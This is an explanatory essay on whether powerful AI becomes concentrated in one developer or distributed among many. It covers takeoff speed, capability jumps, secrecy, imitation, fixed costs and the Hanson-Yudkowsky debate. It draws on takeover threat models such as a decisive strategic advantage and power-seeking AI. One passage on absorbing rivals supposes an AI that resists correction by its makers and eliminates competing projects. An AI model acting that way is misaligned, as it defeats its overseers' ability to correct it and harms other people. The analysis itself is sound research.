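# Technical and social factors that decide whether powerful AI stays distributed or becomes concentrated

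## What it means for powerful AI to be distributed, and how the factors are sorted

Artificial intelligence that could do nearly all human intellectual work might appear in many places at about the same time, or in one place well before any other. AI is distributed if many projects have systems of similar strength, and concentrated if one project, or a handful, is far ahead of the rest. The difference affects how much power a developer could gain, how much depends on the care that any single developer takes, and what governments could do about either. The literature calls the extreme form of concentration a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one project or coalition is far enough ahead to dominate the world if it chose to.

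Whether powerful AI becomes concentrated is a separate question from whether it is dangerous, though people often conflate the two. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the case for worrying about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, and does not regard a sudden or concentrated arrival as essential to it. Many systems from many projects could, in aggregate, disempower people, so a distributed outcome would not necessarily be a good one.

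### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR), a project that tried to draw the debate about catastrophic risk from advanced AI as one large diagram. The project built on an earlier map of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, according to its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). Each node in the diagram is a hypothesis, and each arrow is a probabilistic influence of one hypothesis on another. Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth presented the module on distribution, "HLMI is Distributed", in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021).

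High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do. They can do this "individually or collectively", so many specialised systems would count together even if no single one matched a person at every task. Martin and Eth preferred the term to "artificial general intelligence" and similar terms because many people read assumptions about the nature of intelligence into those.

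Takeoff is the transition from HLMI, or something just short of it, to far more capable systems. Takeoff speed is how fast AI and the economy grow once HLMI exists, and people often state it as a doubling time. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. One that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. People in this debate take such growth rates seriously. Based only on the agricultural and industrial revolutions, Martin and Eth would expect the next such transition to bring a doubling time of days to weeks. They then adjust this estimate for how hard it proves to improve AI further.

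Takeoff speed can be measured by AI capability or by economic output. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an older definition of each kind. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with decades or centuries being slow, months to years moderate, and minutes to days fast. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even that would be faster than any growth in the historical record. A recent economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also uses capability. Its takeoff begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, which takes 18 months at full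 speed.

Martin and Eth define the new doubling time as the one that holds after HLMI has matured as a technology. By then, one project may long since have pulled away from the others, or failed to. The months before maturity probably matter most for who leads, and a measure of capability captures them better than a measure of world output. The two measures may also diverge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes takeoff, how quickly capabilities improve, from diffusion, how quickly they transform the economy, and reports that researchers disagree about how closely the two are linked. If the link is loose, AI research could advance quickly while economic statistics barely change.

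An intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing kind of fast takeoff. The idea goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Martin and Eth define an intelligence explosion as a process in which HLMI speeds up the improvement of its own hardware or software until progress is close to vertical over a wide range.

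Mathematically, the contrast is between exponential and hyperbolic growth. If capability *y* grows in proportion to itself, dy/dt = ky, the doubling time never changes. If the growth *rate* also rises with capability, as in dy/dt = ky², each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical process can follow that curve to its end, so a claim of hyperbolic growth always means that growth follows the curve for a long while and then reaches some limit.

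Whether AI improvement feeds on itself depends on how much further improvement each round makes possible. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares this to *k*, the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium goes on to produce. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives three conditions for an explosion in AI capability through software: further gains in intelligence must not become steeply harder, there must be no ceiling just above the human level, and the bottleneck must be intelligence rather than a physical process that can't be sped up. An explosion could also come through hardware, if AI designs more and better chips, which then run more AI to design further chips. This could happen even if no individual system got smarter.

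A jump, which Martin and Eth call a discontinuity, is a rise in capability much larger and quicker than the earlier trend implies, from causes other than self-improvement. Adding a single missing component that suddenly makes everything else work would produce one. Their model allows for a jump followed by an explosion, either one without the other, or neither.

Finally, HLMI is "distributed by default" if capability would end up spread over many comparably powerful systems, assuming nobody deliberately gathers most of the world's research effort into a single project like the Manhattan Project. MTAIR includes this condition because it distinguishes two routes to concentration. A state or coalition may concentrate capability on purpose, which a separate module covers, or concentration may happen without anyone planning it, which the factors below are meant to explain.

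### Concentration of what?

That definition needs to distinguish "systems" from "projects" more carefully than Martin and Eth do. They ask about systems in one place and projects in another, but a single project can run a million copies of its model, and it is unclear whether AI would then count as distributed.

In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, Barnett (2024) argues that people often confuse three kinds of concentration. Development concerns who builds the most advanced models, and a rough measure of its concentration is the leading developers' share of compute, revenue or research breakthroughs. Service concerns who runs the models and offers them to customers. These need not be the developers, since a developer can license a model to hundreds of hosting companies. Control concerns who decides what the AI actually does, and could range from a single head of state commanding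 every major system to billions of users each directing the systems they rent. Barnett judged in October 2024 that development was becoming concentrated, service showed moderately strong signs of consolidating, and control remained fairly diffuse, so the same industry could correctly be called concentrated or decentralised, depending on which kind was meant.

In the comments on Barnett's essay on LessWrong, a reader objected that development, service and control are linked, because whoever dominates development or service could cut everyone else off during a takeoff, and the reader expected that they would. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon's rented servers. Amazon has final control over the servers in a conflict, but it depends on its customers for revenue, can't use all that capacity itself, and in practice lets customers run more or less what they want. Contracts and law might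 one day protect the user of an AI as they protect the holder of a bank account. Barnett added that if a company or government did prove able to seize control, people would have been wrong about how diffuse control was, but the distinction would still hold.

This works as a defence of the vocabulary, but as a forecast it depends heavily on the provider's need for paying customers, which a takeoff might remove. A company that could earn more by using its AI for research than by renting it out would have much less reason to keep renting it out. The dimensions are therefore distinct in concept, but development comes first in an important sense, because a very large lead in it would give its owner the option of concentrating the others.

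The seven factors in MTAIR's list concern AI development. Below, "distributed" and "concentrated" describe the projects that build frontier AI, regardless of how many copies they run or customers they serve. The leader is the most advanced project, and a follower is any project behind it.

### Where the list came from

The factors come from a debate in late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on their shared blog about whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for the sound of such a takeoff.

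Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, which makes tools that improve its own tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built early versions of hypertext, video conferencing and the computer mouse in the 1960s in order to make itself more productive. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the main point, which was that an AI could rewrite the system doing the improving, whereas Engelbart's tools never improved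 the brains that designed them.

On 16 November Hanson posted a list of fifteen factors that decide how much better the best product is than the second best when several firms compete to make, for example, the next lawnmower or mobile phone. Quality varies more between firms if it depends on a few crucial design choices instead of many small ones, if earlier wins help a firm win again, or if the first firm to reach a resource can take it cheaply. It varies less if information leaks, competitors share standards or need one another's inputs, or antitrust authorities step in. Yudkowsky disliked the title ("Friendliness Factors") and suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff". He agreed with every item once Hanson had reworded the framing, and proposed more, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further growth. Hanson added many of these to the list.

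Hanson and Yudkowsky more or less agreed on the relevant factors but still disagreed about the conclusion. Two days later, Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He guessed that Yudkowsky put the chance above 10 percent. Hanson thought history supported the lower figure. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its competitors, but farming and industry spread their gains far more widely, which Hanson thought was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily. Arguments from history are problematic here because each side could choose which transition to treat as the model.

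Yudkowsky returned to the matter in 2013, in section 3.9 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asked why, if knowledge breeds more knowledge, the country with the most of it doesn't keep pulling further ahead. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing at about 8 percent a year, compared with Australia's 3 percent, largely by adopting things that others had already worked out. Chimpanzees, by contrast, fell further and further behind early humans because human genetic innovations never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. An AI takeoff could resemble either case, and Yudkowsky described the two extremes point by point.

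| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | AIs differ so much that relearning from raw data is easier than trading what another AI has learned | AIs are alike enough to trade content, code changes and better algorithms freely |
| Publication | Leading projects keep most of their research to themselves | Selling an innovation pays far better than using it alone, so few stay secret |
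| Number of projects | Few leading projects | A great many projects |
| Source of progress | One project has a basic algorithmic improvement that no other project shares | Most improvement comes from the world economy of AIs or from published research |
| Hardware | One AI spreads onto more and more machines and still acts as a single whole | A large AI lacks internal bandwidth and splits into parts with their own goals |
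| Followers | The leader can shut down or restrict them | They catch up on cheap knowledge, and leaders neither eliminate nor absorb them |
| Size of leads | A late surge turns a seven-day lead into a technological gulf | Leads stay small throughout |

These are deliberate caricatures. Yudkowsky points out that the rows could vary independently, so a world might have many projects that share nothing, or a few that share everything. "Global" also does not mean that everyone benefits. A new cognitive algorithm may pass easily from one AI to another, but it will not run on a human brain. Even in a thoroughly distributed takeoff, biological humans could end up like a poor country in which nobody can invest.

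### The seven factors

Martin and Eth took several of these considerations over in 2021, rearranged them, and split the result into two groups. They call four of the factors mostly technical, and hold that takeoff speed does not heavily influence them:

- Jumps: if capability leaps around the time of HLMI, one project presumably gets there first and starts out alone.
- Fixed costs: if much of the cost of HLMI falls due before it produces anything, few projects can afford to compete.
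- Transfer of improvements: if AIs can easily trade what they have learned, or changes to their code, a leader's advantages spread to others.
- Returns to hardware: if more hardware brings large gains, a leader can turn its profits into a longer lead.

The other three they call mostly social, and hold that takeoff speed influences them heavily:

- Imitation: if copying a successful project is easier than making the original discovery, followers can catch up.
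- Secrecy: if projects keep their major innovations to themselves, followers have less to copy.
- Absorption or elimination of rivals: if leaders buy up, merge with or destroy the projects behind them, fewer remain.

Nearly all the factors in the 2021 list have earlier versions in the table. Transfer corresponds to the row on designs, secrecy to the row on publication, and both imitation and absorption to the row on followers. The exception is fixed costs, which appear in neither Hanson's 2008 list nor Yudkowsky's 2013 comparison. Yudkowsky's comparison assumes few projects at one extreme and many at the other, while including fixed costs makes the number of projects something to explain. The 2021 list also leaves out the possibility that a large AI might split into competing pieces, so it has no factor that could break up a leader from within.

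### The sorting rule

The groups differ in the role that takeoff speed plays. In MTAIR's diagram, no arrow runs from takeoff speed to distribution. In a model of this kind, that means that once all seven factors are known, learning the takeoff speed should not change the probability that powerful AI is distributed: P(distributed | seven factors, speed) = P(distributed | seven factors). Speed can still matter a great deal, but only through its effects on imitation, secrecy and absorption.

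Martin and Eth argue that an intelligence explosion should have no direct bearing on whether one project wins, because everything could accelerate together. Imagine that a follower is six months behind the leader when every process in the world begins to run ten times as fast, including research, leaks, hiring, licensing deals, lawsuits and legislation. The follower is now about 18 days behind, but as many papers, defections and court rulings fit into those 18 days as used to fit into six months. The projects therefore stay in the same order, and the follower has the same chances to catch up.

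Martin and Eth think a faster takeoff would speed up AI development more than the rest of the economy, and human society least of all. Suppose research at the two projects runs ten times as fast, while everything that depends on people keeps its old pace. If a follower's staff take six months to notice an advance, work out how it was done and build their own version, the leader will meanwhile have made five years' worth of progress at the old rate. Governments and courts would fall behind in the same way. This uneven acceleration is the model's only argument for a link between speed and concentration. Martin and Eth call the strength of that link "highly uncertain" because it depends on how uneven the acceleration turns out to be.

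Hanson and Yudkowsky had touched on the same point in 2008. Yudkowsky maintained that a takeoff lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard of. They were arguing about how long the takeoff would last compared with how long other people would need to find out and respond, which can't be determined from the takeoff's speed alone.

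The link takes different forms within the social group. For imitation, as just described, the frontier moves faster than followers can copy. For secrecy, the link is through incentives. When an innovation can directly help make the next one, and the next one comes soon, a developer gains more by using it internally than by selling it. Martin and Eth add that a race towards HLMI may also make competitors more secretive.

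The one clear challenge to the rule itself is Yudkowsky's view that extreme enough speed would produce a single winner almost regardless of the other variables. If he is right, the diagram needs the missing arrow.

### Where the labels fit badly

"Technical" describes the kind of fact a factor is, while "speed-independent" means that faster progress doesn't change it. The two mostly coincide, because technology can advance faster than people and institutions adapt, whereas the degree to which two AI designs are compatible doesn't depend on the date. But they don't have to coincide, and Martin and Eth write "mostly" in front of both labels.

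Fixed costs are the clearest example of a factor that is both technical and social. The amount of computing needed to train a frontier model is an engineering fact, but whether the bill keeps competitors out depends on markets and finance: who can borrow, what investors believe, whether a government will pay, and whether chip makers will sell. A sum that no university could pay may be no obstacle to a company that can sell shares. Raising money also takes time, so the barrier may also depend on how fast AI advances. In a takeoff that lasted weeks, a follower could not arrange a loan, let alone build a data centre, so a barrier that can be overcome at today's pace might become absolute.

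The same goes for returns to hardware, to a lesser degree. The curve that relates computing power to capability is technical, but by Martin and Eth's own account, a leader pulls ahead by reinvesting profits in more hardware or seizing computing power by other means. Reinvestment requires customers to provide the profits and factories to make the chips. If the takeoff happens faster than factories can produce new chips, reinvestment matters little and the lead depends on who owned the hardware at the start.

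Some of the social factors have technical parts too. How easily a follower can imitate a leader depends on how much a finished product reveals about how it was made, which is more a technical matter than a social one. Absorption also fits its group awkwardly, because Martin and Eth give two things that would make it more likely, and neither is takeoff speed. One is a race between projects. The other is HLMI that resists correction by its makers and might eliminate rivals where a more docile system would hold back. Takeoff speed could plausibly matter as well, since regulators who need two years to review a merger could not act in time during a six-month takeoff, but that link is an inference. The boundary between groups is also unclear. A government that forces the leading laboratories to merge has absorbed rivals, which counts under "by default", but it has also gathered research effort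 into one project, which by definition does not.

Jumps in capability seem to belong most securely in the technical group, but whether they do depends on what capability is plotted against. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that progress will be approximately continuous relative to inputs (computing power, research effort and data), not calendar time. Suppose AI systems take over much of AI research, so that the amount of thinking that goes into the next model rises a hundredfold within a year. Capability may leap when plotted against dates, yet the same rise could be exactly on trend when plotted against the labour that went into it. Martin and Eth would not call this a jump, since their definition excludes self-improvement. They would attribute it to the feedback loop, and so to takeoff speed. An outsider who saw only release dates and test scores would have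 trouble telling which it was. Jumps are therefore independent of takeoff speed as long as they are measured against inputs, but much of the evidence about them is plotted against time.

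## Sudden jumps in capability

A jump concentrates AI because some project has to make it first. Suppose two projects follow the same path a month apart. While progress is smooth, the follower's systems are one month's progress worse than the leader's, which is rarely much. But if the leader makes a jump, its systems are far more capable than anything the follower can run for the next month. If capability rises at a rate *r* and the follower is a time *τ* behind, the leader is ahead by *rτ* in ordinary times and by about *rτ* + *J* just after a jump of size *J*. The jump increases the capability lead, which is how far apart the two projects are at one moment, without changing the time lead, which is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level.

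This argument doesn't depend on takeoff speed, because *J* can be large even if *r* is small. Martin and Eth accordingly assume that a jump leaves a single leading project, though only "to begin with".

### Routes to a jump

AI could jump from well below HLMI to HLMI, from HLMI to something far beyond it, or both. How the first jump might happen depends on whether the necessary hardware or software arrives last.

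If people know how to build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but nobody yet has enough computing power, the size of the final jump depends on how capable a system with slightly less compute would be. If it would be nearly as capable, projects reach HLMI gradually and those with smaller budgets stay close behind. If it would be much weaker, the first project to assemble enough compute has HLMI while the rest have far inferior systems. This second outcome requires the relationship between compute and capability to depart from its earlier trend somewhere near HLMI. Martin and Eth suspect that whether this happens depends on the type of AI. Their model gives each type a fixed probability, and they concede that this part needs much more detail.

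If software comes last, the final piece of research might be quite small and still cause a jump, because it makes all the other pieces work. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* calls this a case of "missing gears" and gives whole brain emulation as the likely example. An emulation is a copy of a human brain detailed enough for a computer to run as a working mind. A project that was 99 percent complete would presumably have far less than 99 percent of the abilities. Hanson doubts most stories of sudden gains but accepts this one, because an emulation that almost works is not much use.

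If there is no missing gear, the size of the last breakthrough depends on how many remain. Martin and Eth assume for simplicity that the remaining breakthroughs are about equally large. If HLMI is *n* breakthroughs away, the last one covers 1/*n* of the distance, which is half if there are two and 1 percent if there are a hundred. For a rough scale, they counted three major paradigms in the history of AI (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. An "intermediate" number of remaining breakthroughs means about as many as there have been so far, or somewhat more.

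| Remaining before HLMI | New paradigms | Breakthroughs | Is the last step large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 | Probably |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 | Probably not |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 | No |

These are placeholders, since Martin and Eth had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, whom they quote, listed four that remained: language or common sense, cumulative learning, discovering hierarchy, and managing one's own mental activity. Four would seem to count as "few", though each might be a series of breakthroughs by the other way of counting. The number also depends on the path to HLMI, since several sets of breakthroughs might lead there and researchers can often substitute more compute for a missing idea.

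A bigger problem with the "few" row is that it includes zero. Martin and Eth treat short timelines as evidence that few breakthroughs remain, and few breakthroughs as a reason to expect a jump. But if existing methods plus more compute are enough, there is no last breakthrough to cause a jump. Capability then rises with compute, and whether it jumps depends on the hardware question above. Fast progress with familiar methods is therefore weaker evidence for a jump than the model implies, and may well be evidence against one.

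Spare hardware can make any of these jumps larger. In a hardware overhang, far more computing power already exists when HLMI arrives than a single copy needs. If a copy needs 1,000 chips and its developer owns a million, the developer can run a thousand copies on the first day, or fewer copies at higher speed. Martin and Eth do not count an overhang as a jump in its own right, because gradual progress towards the human level would use it up. Slightly weaker systems would already be running on those million chips, and each new version would make somewhat better use of them. The overhang matters when something else has caused a sudden rise in capability, because the new system can then use all the spare capacity at once.

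### Jumps and intelligence explosions

An intelligence explosion could also leave one project far ahead, and it could look much like a jump on a chart. But a jump is a single step, after which progress may continue at its old rate. Either can happen without the other, and Martin and Eth classify several well-known positions by whether they involve a jump, an intelligence explosion, both, or neither.

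| | No intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **No jump** | Growth without a step, though possibly very fast (Hanson, and a generic sceptic) | Growth that steepens without a step (Christiano) |
| **Jump** | A step, then growth at an ordinary rate (nobody they list) | A step, with runaway growth at once or later (Yudkowsky) |

Of the four positions in the summary, only Yudkowsky's predicts that AI will end up concentrated. Christiano also expects an explosion, but with many comparable systems. The prediction of concentration therefore goes with expecting a jump rather than an explosion. Four positions are a small sample, and Yudkowsky has other reasons to expect a single winner, but this pattern is what we would expect if everyone can advance together during an explosion but not during a jump.

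### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for jumps in other technologies to get a base rate for AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, but is now 800, it has made 100 years' worth of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years. The investigation classes a jump as large if it is at least 100 years, and as robust if the researchers judged that the new point fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

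AI Impacts (2019) started from around ninety suggestions and ended up with 38 trends. Twelve of these contained at least one large, robust jump, and all of the jumps came from ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental ballistic missile. The researchers had chosen trends that they thought likely to contain jumps, so the proportion, about a third, is closer to an upper limit. These jumps made up about 1.4 percent of new data points but contributed, on average, 14 percent of a trend's total progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not that common.

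Several of the ten resemble the routes to HLMI. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They depended on newly discovered physics and on a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material, so nobody could have started with a much weaker nuclear bomb and gradually improved it. The steamship *Great Eastern*, by contrast, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea to build one that large. It lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

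*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers the possibility that AI will be more like big ships and buildings, which are mostly scaled-up versions of things that already exist, than like lasers or nuclear weapons. A jump could still happen, because the size of record-setting buildings tracked the underlying technology very poorly. One AI developer might decide to spend far more than anyone else. Its rivals would then know roughly how to match the result, and would mainly lack the money or the willingness to risk it.

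AI Impacts looked at two trends in AI: the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the error rates of image-recognition systems around the time of AlexNet, the neural network that won a major contest in 2012. Neither trend contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the earlier rate, but both contained smaller ones. One chess rating was four years ahead of the earlier trend, and AlexNet was a few years ahead. A four-year lead would matter little in shipbuilding, but it would give a developer of frontier AI a very large advantage over its competitors.

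### The trend in frontier models

The best single measure of recent AI capability is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research institute Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores of frontier models from 2025 and 2026 have stayed very close to a straight line over time. Using data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the highest score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

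Thirteen reasoning models set records in that period. The two furthest above the line, OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, were each about 1.6 points above it, equivalent to about six weeks of progress. Epoch fitted the line to these same models, so they sit slightly closer to it than they otherwise would, but a jump large enough to transform the competition would still be visible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the line when it set the record in June 2026. By 1 September, no model in Epoch's data had beaten Fable 5's score, and the line had risen nearly three points above it. A record model released on 12 November would have had to score above 174, almost 12 points more than Fable 5, to exceed Epoch's 90 percent prediction band.

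The clearest break comes at the start of that line, in September 2024. Before reasoning models, the record rose by only 6 points a year. The new line starts about 4.7 points above the old one, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve by how well each predicted later models. On three of four measures, the best fit was two separate lines, with a one-off jump between them and progress two to three times faster after it. This matches the historical cases, where Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had sharply changed their growth rate at some point, and that in 14 of these a change coincided with a jump.

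I would not lean heavily on the nine months, though.

Some of the apparent jump may come from the decision to fit two lines. Other accelerating curves fit almost as well, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a steeper slope from April 2024, before any reasoning model existed, with no sudden jump. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss a jump in a model that a developer kept private. The most likely candidate for a jump in 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it brought about half a year's progress in two months, though a temporary rise in compute could explain this.

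### How lumpy is progress?

Hanson would not be surprised by the straight line, because he has long argued that a few big advances rarely account for most innovation. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his list of fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team could find an innovation powerful enough to outpace the rest of the world. Several concern sudden jumps. In 60 years of AI research, a system's overall architecture had made only a modest difference to its performance. Progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. Brains, like cities and economies, seem to work well because of many capable details, with no master design that a team could discover all at once.

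The list is very compressed, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that its claims were much stronger than the studies cited for them. It has still held up fairly well. Reasoning models are about the best candidate for a big new idea since then, and they changed the slope of the ECI much more than its level. The historical survey also supports Hanson. AI Impacts found 4.6 jumps per trend in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, but only 0.7 per trend in everything else, and HLMI is about as far from a single feature as a technology can be. Nuclear weapons delivered about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy per unit of weight, but it isn't clear that they made that energy any cheaper.

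The main reply is that usefulness can jump even when test scores improve smoothly. Martin and Eth imagine a language model that scores 99 percent on some test, and a successor with ten times the compute that scores 99.9 percent. Errors have fallen tenfold for a tenfold increase in compute, exactly on trend. But perhaps the smaller model can plan a day ahead and write news articles, while the larger one can plan a year ahead and run a company. This could happen if a single error ruins a long task. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time almost never finishes a 1,000-step task, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes more than a third of the time.

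This objection applies to the ECI, and Epoch AI warns that a straight line on the index need not mean a straight line in anything else people care about. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate. If that ratio held, 14 points a year would mean tasks about seven times longer every year. Time horizons track usefulness more closely than most test scores do, and they hadn't jumped by early 2026 either. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at a 50 percent success rate and on or just below it at 80 percent. This makes a hidden jump less likely, at least in software work, but it is much weaker evidence about AI's ability to run a company.

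Single tests can mislead in the other direction. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in early 2026, and Fable 5 later scored 88 percent. Yet Fable 5 was almost exactly on trend on the ECI. A benchmark score usually follows an S-shaped curve as general capability rises, so steady progress looks sudden while models pass through the steep middle. Some leaps may also be real but narrow. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, while scores on a coding benchmark rose only from 56.3 to 69.9.

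### How long the leader stays alone

Aviation provides a well-documented precedent for hidden jumps in usefulness. Aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range from 1903, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly the whole way. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they travelled about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace describes a similar threshold for intercontinental missiles, and points out that anyone watching the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump.

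This weakens the case for concentration, because rivals are following the same trends. Several other crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic when Alcock and Brown succeeded. If a project crosses a threshold of usefulness because it is two months ahead on a smooth trend, a follower on the same trend crosses it two months later. In the notation used earlier, *J* may be enormous, but it lasts only for *τ*. A missing gear is more dangerous because followers may not know what they lack, and the leader stays alone until they find it, copy it or get there by another route.

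OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the ECI data for almost a year, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. It scored about 3 points above the trend at the time, equal to half a year's progress, and no model passed it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Reasoning models gave OpenAI a shorter lead, since the Chinese company DeepSeek passed o1-preview's score in about four months. Neither lead came close to a decisive strategic advantage. A lead of the same length could matter far more if the jump enabled a project's AI to do most of its research, because the leader would then be pulling further ahead while the others were still working out how to follow.

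## Fixed costs and the returns to more hardware

Even if progress is perfectly smooth, a developer can end up nearly alone because few others can afford the fixed costs of competing. A project must pay a fixed cost, such as the cost of training a model, before it serves its first customer, and the amount is the same whether it goes on to serve a thousand people or a billion. The leader could then pull further ahead of the few other projects that can pay, if better AI brings in money to buy more chips.

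### How many projects a market can support

Economists usually start from a model that Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838. Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same service, and each unit costs *c* to supply. The price falls in a straight line as total output *Q* rises, so *p* = *a* − *bQ*. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the others produce. When no firm wants to change its choice, each one sells (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)) units at a margin of (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1). Multiplying the two gives what each firm earns before fixed costs:

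*S*/(*n* + 1)², where *S* = (*a* − *c*)²/*b*

*S* is the size of the market. Doubling the number of customers, without changing their tastes, would halve *b* and so double *S*. A firm can stay in business only if its earnings cover its fixed cost *F*, so the market has room for about √(*S*/*F*) − 1 firms.

| Market size *S* | Fixed cost *F* | Firms that can cover their costs |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 | 9 |
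| 900 | 225 | 1 |
| 22,500 | 225 | 9 |

The number of firms that can compete depends on the cost of competing relative to the size of the market. A 25-fold rise in that cost would reduce nine firms to one, but if the market also grew 25-fold, all nine would survive. A $10 billion training run may therefore be a lower barrier in a $1 trillion market than a $100 million run was in a $1 billion market.

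The square root arises because a new entrant takes some of its rivals' sales and also drives down the price. The number of firms the market can support therefore grows slowly. *S*/*F* must quadruple for the market to go from one firm to three, and quadruple again to go from three to seven.

The model's main weakness here is that it treats *F* as given. AI developers choose how much to spend, and if most customers choose the best AI model, each developer has a reason to spend more as the market grows. Economists call this an endogenous sunk cost. *F* then rises with *S*, as in the last row of the table, and a market 25 times larger has room for no more firms than before.

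### What the frontier costs

Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Developers have since become more secretive, so later comparisons rely on estimates of the computation used in training. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It estimates that GPT-5, from August 2025, took about three times as many as GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 4 took 24 times as many as GPT-4, but it labels both of these later figures speculative.

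The cost of competing includes both a training run and the experiments that lead up to it. The best public evidence on the total is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the prospectus to estimate how Anthropic divided its computing between customers and everything else.

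| Anthropic, $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Cost of serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Left after serving them | 0.14 | 13.91 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

The last two rows are roughly the two sides of the Cournot condition. In early 2025, Anthropic's revenue minus the cost of serving its customers would have paid for about 12 percent of its research compute. A year later it would have paid for that compute more than twice over. The cost of competing had risen fivefold, an increase of billions, but revenue had risen fourteenfold, so by this measure the barrier fell. However, Anthropic's revenue is only part of the market, and the company may have taken some of that revenue from rivals.

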